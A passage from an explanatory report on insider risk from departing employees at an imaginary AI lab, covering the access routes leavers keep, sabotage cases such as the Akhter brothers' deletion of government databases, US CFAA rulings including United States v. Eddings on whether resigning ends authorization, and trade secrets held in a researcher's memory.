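Cappelli said in 2005 that some employers failed to disable departing employees' access, while others went through the steps but missed "one access control gap". PropertyCasualty360's *Secret Service, CERT Analyze Insider Computer Sabotage* (2005) quotes her warning that a dismissed system administrator can be especially powerful. Companies can easily miss these gaps because they usually close accounts by searching for a person's name, and much of what the person can use is under another name or on another company's system.

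- Shared passwords keep working until the team changes them. In the technology study, 23% of the attackers used shared accounts.
- A leaver may know a colleague's password. About 30% of the attackers used someone else's username and password.
- Some people create extra accounts before they go, as 12% of the attackers did. An administrator who doesn't know about such an account won't look for it.
- Service accounts belong to programs rather than people. The engineer who set one up may remember the password, and colleagues may hesitate to change it in case the program stops.
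- API keys are strings of characters that let software use a service without anyone logging in. A leaver may have a copy in a personal notebook or an old piece of code.
- An open session can outlast the account. If someone logged in before the employer disabled the account, the connection may continue until it expires or an administrator ends it.
- Personal phones and home computers may hold downloaded files, saved passwords and open sessions. The employer can't collect them with the badge.
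- Vendors and customers issue accounts too. If the lab doesn't tell its data supplier that an engineer has left, the supplier has no reason to close the engineer's account.

Employees can also keep access they no longer need when they change jobs within a company. Kowalski and colleagues describe a woman in a telecommunications company's payroll department who moved to a post that didn't require access to payroll accounts, but nobody removed her access. She gave an associate confidential details of 1,500 employees, which he used to commit more than 100 identity thefts. A definition based on affiliation would have counted her as an insider throughout, because she was still an employee, but it would not have prompted anyone to check what she could access.

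Closing accounts also does not remove malicious code that someone has already planted. In one of the sabotage cases, a system administrator at a defense manufacturer moved the software that ran production onto a single server and obtained the only backup tapes. After the company dismissed him, a hidden program he had left behind deleted the software without his having to log in again. The company put the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

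### The Akhter brothers

On February 18, 2025, the Washington company Opexus fired the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter during an online meeting after discovering that Sohaib had a felony conviction. Opexus supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and stored data for some of them. Within an hour or so of the firing, about 96 databases of government information had been deleted.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives the times, all approximate:

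| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 p.m. | Opexus fires the brothers and disables Sohaib's account |
| 4:55 p.m. | Sohaib tries to connect and fails; Muneeb connects and tells his brother that he still has access |
| 4:56 p.m. | Muneeb locks other users out of an agency's database, then orders its deletion |
| 4:58 p.m. | He deletes a Department of Homeland Security database |
| 4:59 p.m. | He asks an AI tool how to clear the system logs |
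| 5:52 p.m. | The deletions end |
| 6:22 to 6:28 p.m. | He copies 1,805 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) from his company laptop to a USB drive |

The brothers also still had their company laptops. Three days after the firing, someone working with them wiped both machines by reinstalling the operating systems. When Muneeb drove to Texas on February 24, he took an identity card issued by a government agency.

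Muneeb pleaded guilty on April 15, 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. That page, updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing on December 16, 2026. A jury convicted Sohaib on May 7 of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm, according to the department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges*.

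Opexus closed one brother's account on time, but that was not enough because the other was still connected. Bishop and colleagues' ranking method would have linked the two, unlike an offboarding checklist that treats each person separately.

In CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*, a company spokesperson acknowledges that "the terminations were not handled in an appropriate manner" and says that Opexus has since retrained its human resources staff. Opexus ran seven-year background checks before hiring the brothers in 2023 and 2024, which just missed their 2015 convictions, on guilty pleas, for conspiring to access government computers. The company has since extended its checks to ten years.

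The agencies had even less control because the brothers worked for a supplier, Opexus. An agency that stored its data with Opexus could not close the brothers' accounts there and may not have known that they were about to lose their jobs. If Muneeb's dismissal ended his permission, he stopped being an insider under NIST's definition at about 4:50 p.m. and did nearly all of the damage as an outsider. Under CISA's definition, he would remain an insider throughout.

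### The engineer who resigned yesterday

The imaginary lab's engineer doesn't plan to harm anyone, but the access left behind would be just as useful to a criminal who obtained the engineer's old passwords. Suppose, using invented dates here and below, that the engineer resigned with immediate effect on Thursday, December 3, 2026.

| Date | What happens | What the engineer can still reach |
|---|---|---|
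| November 9, 2026 | The engineer accepts a job at another lab and tells nobody | Everything the job requires, with permission |
| December 3 | The engineer resigns and hands in the badge and laptop | The weights, through the main account; also an API key, a shared team password and an account at a data vendor |
| December 4 | The resignation form waits in a manager's inbox | The same |
| December 7 | An administrator disables the main account but doesn't end a session on the engineer's home computer | The session, the API key, the shared password and the vendor account |
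| December 8 | The session expires | The API key, the shared password and the vendor account |
| December 14 | The team changes its shared password | The API key and the vendor account |
| January 2, 2027 | Thirty days have passed since the resignation | The API key and the vendor account |
| January 15 | An audit finds the API key, and the lab cancels it | The vendor account |
| March 1 | The vendor reviews its users and closes the account | Nothing except what the engineer remembers |

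The engineer's last route in stayed open for 12 weeks after December 7, the day the lab would probably record as the end of the engineer's access. The risk depends on what each route leads to. If the API key can fetch the weights, the lab has a serious problem until January 15, but if the key only runs a test program, the forgotten vendor account may matter more.

Until March 1, the engineer has practical access that the lab doesn't know about. Whether using it would be a crime depends on when the lab's permission ended, which is a separate question for the courts.

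The lab can shorten the timeline by giving each person individual credentials and recording every key when it issues one. It can also check vendors' systems on the day someone leaves, and have the human resources system trigger account closures without waiting for a manager. None of this is technically difficult if the lab has an accurate list of who has access to what.

### Fixed periods after the last day

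An organization could avoid these complications by treating everyone who leaves as an insider for a fixed number of days. An insurer that covers theft by employees must similarly decide whether a theft in the week after a resignation counts as an employee's. A fixed period suits a contract because both sides can check a date, whereas they might argue about when the last account stopped working.

The recorded cases don't fit such periods well. One developer in the table below was laid off shortly before Christmas. According to Keeney and colleagues, he used a former coworker's password to change his old employer's website and email its customers. An investigation failed to identify him. About six weeks later he got in again, reset all the network passwords and changed 4,000 pricing records.

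| Act | Approximate days after the job ended | Within 30 days? | Within 60 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muneeb Akhter deletes databases | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| The laid-off developer alters the website | 21 | Yes | Yes |
| The same developer resets the passwords | 65 | No | No |
| Muneeb Akhter uses a customer's airline miles | 286 | No | No |

The developer would have been an insider for his first attack and an outsider for his second, although he used the same knowledge and the same kind of access. The last act in the table is the only one that did not touch the former employer's own systems. According to the indictment, Akhter had copied about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network, and later tried them on email, airline, hotel and bank accounts. Opexus could not have stopped that by closing accounts. The people affected would have had to change their passwords.

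Thirty days is therefore a reasonable length for a review but a poor cutoff for insider status, because a working API key is just as dangerous on the 31st day. A lab that wants a cutoff date in its contracts could still use one, as long as its security staff keep looking for open accounts afterward.

Some employers have deliberately let departing employees keep access indefinitely. A network administrator in the study by Kowalski and colleagues left for a better-paid job, and company policy let him keep his email account. He used it to crash the email server he had built. The company then asked him to help repair the server, and while doing so he installed a modem that let him back in. He read executives' email and passed information about bids to competitors. The company estimated its losses at more than $7 million and went out of business. Under NIST's wording, he was still an insider when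 he crashed the server because he had permission to use the account.

### The case for and against cutting people off at once

The Akhter case is a strong argument for closing accounts before or during a dismissal meeting, since five minutes were enough. An administrator should also end open sessions and arrange to collect equipment. An employer chooses when to dismiss someone, so it can prepare all this in advance and has little reason to leave access open until the paperwork is done.

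Resignations are harder, because the employee chooses the timing and usually has work to hand over. Moore and colleagues say an employer has to weigh productivity between resignation and departure, along with privacy and the cost of the review. If the imaginary lab's engineer is the only person who understands how a training system recovers from a fault, shutting the engineer out at once could cause an outage. The lab might then have to ask the engineer to come back and help, as the company with the broken email server did.

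Depending on one person is dangerous. In another of the technology cases, a company's only system administrator changed all its passwords, quit without notice, and refused to hand the passwords over until the company paid him for his last two days. The company was locked out of its systems for two days before it paid. It could not have cut off his access immediately, because he controlled the accounts. It needed a second administrator before he left.

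A strict policy can also change how people resign. If employees know that the lab escorts leavers to the door, even honest ones have a reason to give no notice, and anyone planning to steal files has a reason to copy them before resigning. Li allegedly uploaded the data before he resigned, and so did the sales representative and the product developer, so cutting off their access at notice would not have prevented those thefts. It would have stopped the man who stole during his two weeks' notice, though his supervisor caught him without such a policy.

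A lab can reduce these problems by treating each kind of access separately. On the day an engineer gives notice, the lab could remove access to the weights and unreleased models but leave email, documents and meetings open until the last day. Most handovers are explanation, and an engineer can explain a training system without being able to copy the weights it produced. The lab should apply the rule to everyone who leaves, so that losing access doesn't look like an accusation.

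Whistleblowers are a harder problem. A researcher who believes a model is unsafe may collect documents for a regulator before leaving, and in the logs this could look exactly like theft for a competitor. A close review of the final two months could therefore expose the researcher, and a manager who wanted to bury the complaint could cut off access immediately to put the evidence out of reach.

The lab could protect against this by preserving departing employees' files and messages unchanged for a set period, and by letting former staff use its internal reporting channel after their accounts close. Someone outside the researcher's management should review the logs. These measures help only if the researcher trusts the lab to keep the files, and a researcher who has decided to go to a regulator may not trust it to do so. Leaving the researcher's access open is a poor alternative, because a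 thief could use the same policy.

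## Former employees and "without authorization" in US computer crime law

Suppose the imaginary lab's engineer logs in the day after resigning, through an account that nobody closed, and copies the model weights. In the United States, whether the login is a federal crime depends largely on whether the lab has withdrawn its permission. Courts have found that a company can withdraw permission without closing the account. It is less clear whether permission ends automatically when an employee resigns.

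The main law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1984 with hackers in mind. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* lists seven kinds of prohibited conduct, including computer-based fraud and obtaining certain information. A person commits the information offense by intentionally accessing a protected computer "without authorization", or in a way that "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtaining information. Practically every computer connected to the internet counts as protected. A company can also sue the violator if the violation costs it at least $5,000 within a year, so some of the leading cases are civil suits.

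The law firm Littler explains that Congress defined "exceeds authorized access" as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person is not entitled to obtain or alter. Congress never defined "without authorization", and most cases about former employees depend on that phrase.

Each federal appeals court, or circuit, covers a group of states. A circuit's published opinions bind the federal trial courts in those states, but its unpublished ones generally do not. The Ninth Circuit covers California, so its cases matter most to OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco. The most detailed ruling on resignations comes from the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware.

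### How the rule developed

Christopher Brekka managed internet marketing for LVRC Holdings, which ran an addiction treatment center in Nevada. In 2003 he emailed company documents to himself and his wife while negotiating to buy a share of the business. The talks failed, and he left in mid-September. Fourteen months later, the company that tracked traffic to LVRC's website noticed that someone had logged in with Brekka's username, which still worked. LVRC sued him over both the emails and the login.

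In *LVRC Holdings v. Brekka*, Judge Ikuta (2009) held that people act without authorization if they use a computer when they never had permission, or after "the employer has rescinded permission." She rejected LVRC's argument that Brekka lost his permission when he began to act against the company's interests, although the Seventh Circuit had accepted that reasoning in another case. She reasoned that permission depends on what the employer does, and that employees would have no reason to know that disloyalty had made their use of a work computer a crime. Brekka still worked for LVRC when he sent the emails, so sending them did not violate the CFAA.

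Ikuta wrote that there was "no dispute" that Brekka would have lacked authorization if he had used the website after he left LVRC. LVRC still lost because it could not show that he was the person who logged in. He had left the password in an email on his old work computer, which other staff used. Ikuta's "no dispute" sentence became important in 2025 because it could mean either that leaving a job ends permission or only that neither side had contested the point.

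Robert Steele, the defendant in a Fourth Circuit case, had been a vice president and backup systems administrator at a company bought by SRA International, a government contractor. He resigned and joined a competitor, then used a "backdoor" account for nine months to read and download documents about SRA's contract bids. The FBI found that he had accessed the server almost 80,000 times. Steele argued that he still had authorization because SRA had not changed the password.

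Judge Diaz (2014) disagreed in *United States v. Steele*. He wrote that the end of the job "logically suggests" the end of permission, but he also relied on the fact that SRA had collected Steele's laptop, barred him from its offices and closed his main account. Steele had also promised in his resignation letter not to use the system again. The court upheld his 48-month prison sentence in an unpublished opinion. The opinion leaves unclear whether resignation alone would have ended his permission.

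Ibrahimshah Shahulhameed worked on Toyota's computer systems through an agency, GlobalSource IT. On the evening of August 23, 2012, after another contractor complained that Shahulhameed was demanding money, Toyota told the agency that one of the two had to leave. A recruiter at the agency phoned Shahulhameed and told him his project was over and not to report to Toyota or contact anyone there. The recruiter repeated this by email around midnight. Shahulhameed logged in at 11:56 p.m. and spent much of the night disabling Toyota's servers, partly through changes as small as swapping the letter O for a zero. Toyota did not disable his account until the next business day.

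In *United States v. Shahulhameed* (2015), Judge Boggs, writing for the Sixth Circuit, found that the phone call and email were enough to establish that Shahulhameed had no authorization. The case is useful for companies that rely on contractors because the agency delivered the message, while Toyota owned the computers. At the imaginary lab, the staffing vendor could probably tell its tester that the lab's permission had ended, as long as the lab had asked it to.

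Prosecutors had charged Shahulhameed with intentionally causing damage without authorization, an offense that even a current employee can commit. According to Judge Costa in *United States v. Thomas*, IT manager Michael Thomas deleted more than 600 of his company's files and set a "time bomb" to lock colleagues out of remote access after he resigned. His job sometimes required him to impair the network, but the Fifth Circuit rejected his argument that this authorized any kind of damage, the law firm Fenwick reports. Prosecutors in a sabotage case may therefore not need to prove when a person's permission to log in ended.

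The Ninth Circuit returned to the subject in the case of David Nosal, a regional director at the recruitment firm Korn/Ferry. After announcing that he would leave, he agreed to stay for a year as a contractor and secretly set up a competitor. Korn/Ferry revoked his computer access on December 8, 2004. It also revoked the access of two colleagues, Becky Christian and Mark Jacobson, after they left. Nosal's former assistant still worked there, and in 2005 Christian and Jacobson used her password three times to get information from Korn/Ferry's database of more than a million executives.

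In 2012 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of charges over files that Nosal's colleagues had copied with their own passwords while they still worked for Korn/Ferry. They had broken the company's rules on using the database, but they had permission to enter it. But on the charges over the borrowed password, Judge McKeown (2016) wrote in *United States v. Nosal* that the three went from "insiders" to "outsiders" once Korn/Ferry revoked their credentials. The assistant could not override the company's decision by lending them her password. McKeown rejected the dissent's focus on the assistant's permission, and said that the case had little in common with asking a spouse to log in and print a boarding pass.

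McKeown's opinion uses "insider" and "outsider" only to describe whether the computer's owner still permits a person to use it, which does not match most security definitions. Nosal was still working for Korn/Ferry under contract, and could ask its staff for research help, when he became an outsider in her sense. An affiliation-based definition that covers contractors would still have counted him as an insider. CISA's definition would count all three as insiders because they once had authorized access.

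### Van Buren's gates

*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police officer who searched a database for a license plate in exchange for a bribe, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins recounts. The Supreme Court held that he did not violate the CFAA by using the database for a bad reason, because he was allowed to use it. The Court described the test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either may or may not enter a computer or a particular part of it.

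The Third Circuit applied this test in August 2025 to two employees of NRA Group, a debt collector, who broke the company's computer rules by sharing a spreadsheet of passwords. The court found no violation without evidence of "code-based hacking", according to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *Van Buren in Action* (2025).

In a footnote to *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court left open whether a contract can make access unauthorized or whether only technical barriers can. This matters for a departing employee whose contract ends access on the last day but whose password still works afterward.

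### United States v. Eddings

The Third Circuit reached the question of resignation four months later, in a case about a job that lasted a week:

- **August 14, 2014.** Jude Denis starts helping the Prostate Cancer Foundation (PCF) to organize a fundraiser. PCF installs a link on her personal computer that opens the email account of a board member, Neil Rodin, without her needing to know the password.
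- **August 21.** Denis, who thought she had a permanent job, turns down what PCF regards as temporary contract work. She emails that she "can't possibly accept it" and sends an invoice for a few thousand dollars. PCF does not pay and stops replying.
- **September 22.** Denis starts reading Rodin's email through the link, which still works. She downloads internal documents and sends them to a friend, Frances Eddings. Eddings later threatens to release thousands of documents unless PCF pays Denis $150,000, plus a 25% fee for herself.
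- **October 1.** PCF disables the link remotely and reports both women to the FBI.

Prosecutors charged the pair under the CFAA but not with extortion. They argued that Denis lost her authorization by resigning on August 21. A jury convicted both women in April 2022, and Denis died soon afterward. Eddings received 18 months' probation, including six months of home confinement, and appealed.

On December 9, 2025, the Third Circuit vacated her conviction by two votes to one and ordered an acquittal. Judge Ambro (2025), in *United States v. Eddings*, held that a resignation does not by itself end an employee's authorization, at least if no contract links the two. His argument has this structure:

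1. People access a computer "without authorization" if they lack permission from whoever controls it.
2. PCF gave Denis permission to use Rodin's account.
3. Once an employer has given permission, only the employer can withdraw it.
4. A resignation is an act of the employee, not the employer.
5. Denis's resignation therefore did not withdraw PCF's permission, and no contract provided that it would.
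6. PCF took no step to withdraw permission before October 1, and Denis did not use the account after that.
7. Denis therefore never used the account without authorization, so Eddings was not guilty of helping her to do so.

Both sides accepted the second premise but disagreed about the third. Ambro relied on the rule in *Brekka* that authorization depends on the employer's actions. He read Ikuta's "no dispute" sentence as reporting what the parties agreed on, and noted that LVRC seems to have either fired Brekka or agreed with him to part ways. The company in *Nosal* had also acted, by revoking the credentials.

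Ambro also noted that someone who resigns may stay on as a contractor, write to a former manager about returning a laptop, or email a supplier to finish some business. Some employers are happy with this and others are not, so he thought employers should decide whether to allow it. If resignation ended permission automatically, using a work account in these ordinary ways could become a crime as soon as the person quit. He added that courts should resolve any doubt about a criminal law's meaning in the defendant's favor.

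### The finished job

Judge Montgomery-Reeves dissented, arguing that "without authorization" just means without permission, and that permission can end without anyone revoking it. The CFAA does not mention revocation. She would have let the jury consider both the resignation and anything the employer did.

In one of Montgomery-Reeves's examples, a celebrity hires an IT contractor to work on her computer remotely and gives him the password. Their contract covers only the job and the price. The contractor finishes the work, logs in again eight weeks later, takes embarrassing material and threatens to sell it to the press. Montgomery-Reeves thought a jury could find that his authorization ended when he finished the job.

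The example is a strong objection to Ambro's third premise. He accepts that a contract might make permission end with the job, without any new act by the employer on the last day. Montgomery-Reeves pointed out that agreeing to such a clause at the start is also an act of the employer. If words at the start can set an end point, a password given for a single repair could presumably carry an obvious limit too. Under Ambro's rule, the contractor might avoid liability unless a court read such a limit into the agreement.

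Ambro's best answer is that people need to know when they are committing a crime. An employee who hears nothing from an employer may believe they still have permission. Montgomery-Reeves replied that the law already protects such people, because prosecutors must prove that the access without authorization was intentional. There was some evidence of what Denis knew, since she texted Eddings that she had deleted the link because she "didn't want to be tempted". Ambro thought this might show a guilty conscience, but Denis could have felt guilty about trying to extort money from a charity, and the message did not suggest that PCF had done anything to withdraw its permission.

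Both judges also discussed a 1984 congressional report that mentions a man who broke into a former employer's system to steal software. The report supports neither side much because it does not specify how he left that job.

Montgomery-Reeves's approach is closer to how people ordinarily talk about permission. Few would think a plumber who kept the key was allowed to come back two months later. But her approach leaves each case to a jury, so a person who has resigned could not be sure in advance whether checking an old account was a crime. Ambro's rule is easier to follow, and an employer can avoid its main disadvantage by sending an email.

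The support engineer from the imaginary lab's chip maker is in much the same position as the IT contractor. If the lab issues a temporary login for an afternoon's work and forgets about it, the engineer may still have permission under Ambro's rule after the fault is fixed. The lab should put an end date in writing when it issues the login.

### What the court left undecided, and why a lockout is not required

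Ambro called the holding narrow and limited it in four ways:

- The court did not decide whether firing someone ends their authorization. He observed that firing, unlike resignation, is an act of the employer.
- An employer may be able to provide by contract that authorization ends on resignation. The court also left open whether a staff manual would be enough if employees had adequate notice of it.
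- The court did not prescribe how an employer must withdraw permission. An email might be enough, and if the employer took some step, a jury decides whether it sufficed.
- Cutting off a person's technical access is not the only way to withdraw permission.

The court ruled against Eddings on the last point. Her lawyer had argued that Denis remained authorized as long as the link worked, so prosecutors had to prove that PCF had locked her out and that she had hacked back in.

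Ambro replied that access and authorization are different. A hacker has access without authorization, while an employee whose password has expired may be authorized but unable to log in. He added that the CFAA also prohibits trafficking in passwords, which would make little sense if anyone with a working password had authorization. In the Toyota case, the agency dismissed Shahulhameed late in the evening. Under Eddings's rule, he would have kept his authorization, even while attacking the servers, until someone at Toyota got to work and closed his account.

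An employer can revoke permission by telling the person, but that alone does not stop them from logging in. A lockout stops the person from using that account and is also good evidence of revocation, as in *Nosal*.

### Quit or fired, open or closed

The grid below combines how the job ended, whether the account still worked, and whether a contract ended access along with the job. "Disabled" means the employer closed the person's account and the person got back in another way, such as with a colleague's password. The grid assumes that the employer took no other step and that the person knew the relevant facts.

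| Account and contract | The employee quit | The employer fired the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Account live, no clause | Authorized in the Third Circuit; unsettled elsewhere | Unauthorized in the Sixth Circuit's view; undecided in the Third |
| Account live, clause ends access with the job | Open, and expressly undecided in the Third Circuit | Probably unauthorized, but no ruling here depends on such a clause |
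| Account disabled, no clause | Unauthorized in the Ninth Circuit; the Third Circuit's reasoning points the same way | Unauthorized under the Ninth Circuit's rule; probably the same elsewhere |
| Account disabled, clause ends access with the job | Unauthorized, as without the clause | Unauthorized, as without the clause |

The law is most settled in the bottom half of the grid. The Ninth Circuit's published opinion in *Nosal* covers people whose credentials the employer has revoked, and Judge Ambro cited it with approval. In those cases, a clause adds little except further evidence that the person knew they lacked authorization.

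Most authorities favor the employer when a fired employee uses an account that was left active, but they are weaker than they look. *Shahulhameed* is unpublished, although Ambro notes that the Sixth Circuit cited it approvingly in a published opinion in 2024. In *Tech Systems, Inc. v. Pyles* (2015), also unpublished, the Fourth Circuit found that a human resources director's authorization to use her company BlackBerry "terminated with her employment". Muneeb Akhter, who deleted government databases minutes after Opexus fired him, pleaded guilty to computer fraud, but a guilty plea sets no precedent.

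Outside the Third Circuit, the hardest case is an employee who resigns but still has a working account, with no contract clause ending access on departure. In the Ninth Circuit, the answer depends on how a court reads the "no dispute" sentence in *Brekka*. Judges Ambro and Montgomery-Reeves disagreed about what that sentence means and how later Ninth Circuit opinions had interpreted it. In the Fourth Circuit, *Steele* suggests that resignation ends permission, but the employer in that case, SRA, had also taken several steps to cut off access.

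The imaginary lab's engineer falls somewhere between Denis and Steele. The engineer handed in a badge and a laptop on December 3, and one of the facts that counted against Steele was that SRA had collected his laptop. Ambro stressed that Denis resigned "without so much as a response from the employer". If the lab replied to the engineer's resignation and confirmed that the job ended that day, a jury might treat the reply as a step to withdraw permission. If the resignation form sat unanswered in a manager's inbox, the engineer may still have had authorization on December 4, and so would still have been an insider under NIST's definition.

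On December 7 an administrator disabled the engineer's main account. This was clearly a step by the lab, so permission probably ended by then, provided the engineer knew about the change. The data vendor controls its own system and may also have to withdraw permission for the forgotten account there.

### When prosecutors will bring a case

Prosecutors also follow the Justice Department's charging policy, *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, last updated in May 2022, a month after the jury convicted Eddings. For most offenses involving access without authorization, they may bring charges only if nobody with the power to permit the access had permitted it under any circumstances, the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, and prosecution would serve the department's goals.

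Under the policy, prosecutors also will not bring an "exceeds authorized access" case on the theory that a written agreement "automatically withdrew" permission once some condition was met. The department's examples are minor breaches of website terms, such as embellishing a dating profile, and the rule does not formally cover charges of access "without authorization". But a clause that ends access on resignation also withdraws permission automatically, so a prosecutor might hesitate to rely on it alone.

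An express revocation is safer. The department will treat people as unauthorized once they receive and understand an unambiguous message, such as a cease-and-desist letter. Prosecutors can also prove knowledge through technical barriers, even ineffective ones, or through the person's own statements. Steele's promise in his resignation letter would be good evidence of that knowledge.

The policy guides only federal prosecutors. It gives defendants no rights they can enforce in court, and it does not stop a company from suing a former employee.

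### Other recent rulings

There is no sign that the Third Circuit has reheard *Eddings*. Cozen O'Connor's *Notice of Appeal* (2026), a law firm newsletter from last winter, lists two other cases in which the court had granted rehearing. One was the NRA Group case, in which the court made minor changes and kept the result. The Supreme Court declined to review that case on March 30, 2026, according to Mealey's *High Court Denies Debt Firm’s Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers* (2026). The refusal does not bear directly on resignations, because the case concerned people who were employees when they broke the rules.

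Trial courts have recently sided with employers when people used their systems after being dismissed. In September 2025, three months before the *Eddings* ruling, a federal magistrate judge in Florida ruled that an account executive had violated the CFAA by accessing a tax service's information after it fired him, but she left damages undecided (Bloomberg Tax's *Tax Firm Mostly Prevails in Ex-Employee Unauthorized Access Suit* (2025)). In March 2026 a federal court in California let a carpenters' union continue its suit against a former human resources director, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026). The union alleges that she kept its laptop and continued to use its systems after her termination, and that it spent more than $5,000 on security measures as a result. The court decided only that these allegations, if true, would support a claim.

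Civil suits may also be getting easier to bring in some states. McCarthy (2026), in *Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA ‘Loss’ Beyond Technological Harm*, describes a Tenth Circuit ruling that may let companies in Colorado and several neighboring states count a wider range of costs toward the $5,000 minimum. The ruling concerns a company's losses, so it does not help decide when a former employee's permission ended.

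### What an employer has to do

HRD's *Third Circuit ruling compels HR to promptly revoke system access after resignations*, an article for human resources managers, concludes from the ruling that employers should explicitly revoke access when someone resigns. A lab can do this at three points.

When the lab hires someone or issues a login, it can state in a signed agreement that permission to use any of its systems ends with the job or project, no matter who ends it. Courts have not settled whether such a clause is enough, but it gives the person notice. The lab should use the clause for contractors and outside evaluators too, since Denis was at most a temporary worker and had signed a confidentiality agreement that did not mention when her access would end.

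When the person leaves, the lab should tell them in writing that permission has ended for every account, key and device, including any it has forgotten to close. PCF could have done this with one sentence to Denis on August 21. The lab should keep proof that the person received the message. If a vendor employs the person, the lab can send the message itself and also ask the vendor to pass it on. If the lab wants the person's help with a handover, it can name the accounts they may still use and the date that permission ends.

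It should then close the accounts as part of its usual offboarding. Closing them protects the weights more than any letter does, but the letter covers any accounts an administrator misses. In *Steele*, SRA had closed the main account but overlooked the backdoor, and its other steps helped persuade the court that Steele had no permission to use either.

### Theft by someone who still had permission

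A person can be innocent under the CFAA and still be liable for stealing trade secrets. The CFAA's information offense covers getting into a computer without permission, whereas the Economic Espionage Act makes trade-secret theft a crime and covers taking, copying or possessing secret information. The jury in *Nosal* also convicted Nosal on two counts under that Act, and McKeown upheld those convictions separately.

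The difference matters most for people who copy files before they leave. Xuechen Li probably still had permission to use xAI's systems when he allegedly uploaded its data. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, an employee does not lose that permission by acting disloyally. xAI's trade secret claim against him does not depend on when his permission ended.

Trade-secret law also has gaps. In the NRA Group case, the Third Circuit held that the shared passwords were not trade secrets. Law360 reports that the court also reminded employers that they could sue for breach of contract, business torts, fraud or negligence. For the imaginary lab, these other laws would matter most if the engineer copied the weights on December 4 and a court found that the lab had not yet withdrawn its permission.

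## Researchers who leave with knowledge in their heads

The researcher who left the imaginary lab six months ago took no files and has no account to close, so computer crime law offers the lab very little. What the researcher still has is a memory of the lab's methods, failed experiments and approval rules. CISA and NPSA count such a person as an insider with no time limit. An argument for doing so rests on the knowledge itself:

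1. Insiders are dangerous because they hold a privileged position inside an organization's defenses.
2. What a person knows about the organization is part of that position.
3. An organization can take back a badge or a login, but it cannot take back knowledge.
4. A researcher who leaves therefore keeps part of the position and remains an insider.

The first premise is true, but knowledge usually does harm in combination with access. Knowing the systems presumably helped the attackers in the Secret Service and CERT study who got back in after losing their access. But many attackers in that study also used other people's passwords, so it is hard to tell how many could have got back in with knowledge alone.

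The second premise holds only for knowledge that came with the job and that outsiders cannot easily get. A researcher who remembers a published paper has no advantage over anyone else who read it.

The third premise is literally true, but an organization can often change the thing the person knows about. For example, if the lab gives someone else the power to approve exceptions, the researcher's memory of the old arrangement is no longer useful.

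The conclusion goes too far even if all three premises hold, because someone who keeps one part of an insider's position is like an insider only in that respect. Bishop and colleagues' ranking handles this better than a yes-or-no label. It can give the researcher a high score for knowing the training methods and a zero for reading the weights. Labs most fear losing the weights, and the researcher can't cause that loss from memory alone, because nobody can memorize a large model's weights. The researcher could still advise a thief on where to look.

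### What the researcher remembers, and for how long it matters

Some of what the researcher knows is about the lab's defenses, such as who approves exceptions or which alarms nobody answers. This knowledge can be very useful to an intruder, but it goes out of date whenever the lab changes its staff, software or procedures, and the lab can make such changes deliberately for that purpose.

Specific secrets, such as a training method or a list of failed experiments, are more useful to a competitor than to someone trying to break into the lab. A competitor who knows which experiments failed can skip them. The lab cannot make a good method stop working, so knowledge of the method loses value only when others discover it, the lab publishes it, or something better replaces it.

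General skill includes judging whether a training run is going wrong and picking the experiment most likely to succeed. It lasts for years and usually improves with use. A researcher may have learned much of it at the lab and arrived with some of it already.

| What the researcher remembers | What makes it less useful | Can the lab speed that up? | Can it be a trade secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can approve an exception | A new procedure | Yes, within days | Possibly |
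| An unpublished training method | Rediscovery, publication or a better method | Only by moving ahead or publishing | Yes |
| How to rescue a failing training run | Years without practice | No | Generally not |

There are few measurements of how quickly AI secrets lose their value, but one company's publication rules give a clue. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites Financial Times reporting that Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. If the company is willing to publish a method after six months, it presumably thinks most of the competitive advantage has gone by then. However, it may never publish its most valuable methods, so six months is a poor guide to how long those keep their value.

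### Secrets held in memory

Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It can apply to information a person has only memorized. Robert Martin, a pension analyst at an Ohio actuarial firm with about 500 clients, set up his own company while still employed there, then resigned in 2003. He took no confidential client documents but remembered enough about the clients to win over 15 of them, and the firm sued.

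In *Al Minor & Assoc., Inc. v. Martin* (2008), the Ohio Supreme Court ruled against Martin, a former employee who argued that the firm should not control the use of his memory and that it could have asked him to sign a contract but never did. The court reasoned that the state's statute protects "information" and does not distinguish between a written list and a memorized one. Martin had to pay $25,973 in fees that the firm would have earned, but the trial court did not order him to stop competing.

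The ruling makes sense, because otherwise a thief who memorized information would be better off than one who photocopied it. The same reasoning applies easily to an AI lab, where a training method that fits in a few sentences is easier to memorize than a list of clients and could be worth much more.

A California appeals court ruled in *Hooked Media v. Apple* (2020) that a company must prove improper acquisition or actual use of its secret, and that the defendant's knowledge of it is not enough, according to an analysis on the legal news site JD Supra. A departed researcher may therefore go on knowing the lab's secrets but has a duty not to use or disclose them. That duty comes from the nature of the information and how the researcher learned it, so it would exist even if no security program classified the researcher as an insider.

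### PepsiCo v. Redmond

A rule against using secrets is hard to enforce when the only record is in someone's head. In 1995 a federal appeals court dealt with this by temporarily keeping William Redmond out of his new job. Redmond had run PepsiCo's California business, which brought in more than $500 million a year. In November 1994 he accepted a job at Quaker Oats, whose Gatorade competed with PepsiCo's All Sport.

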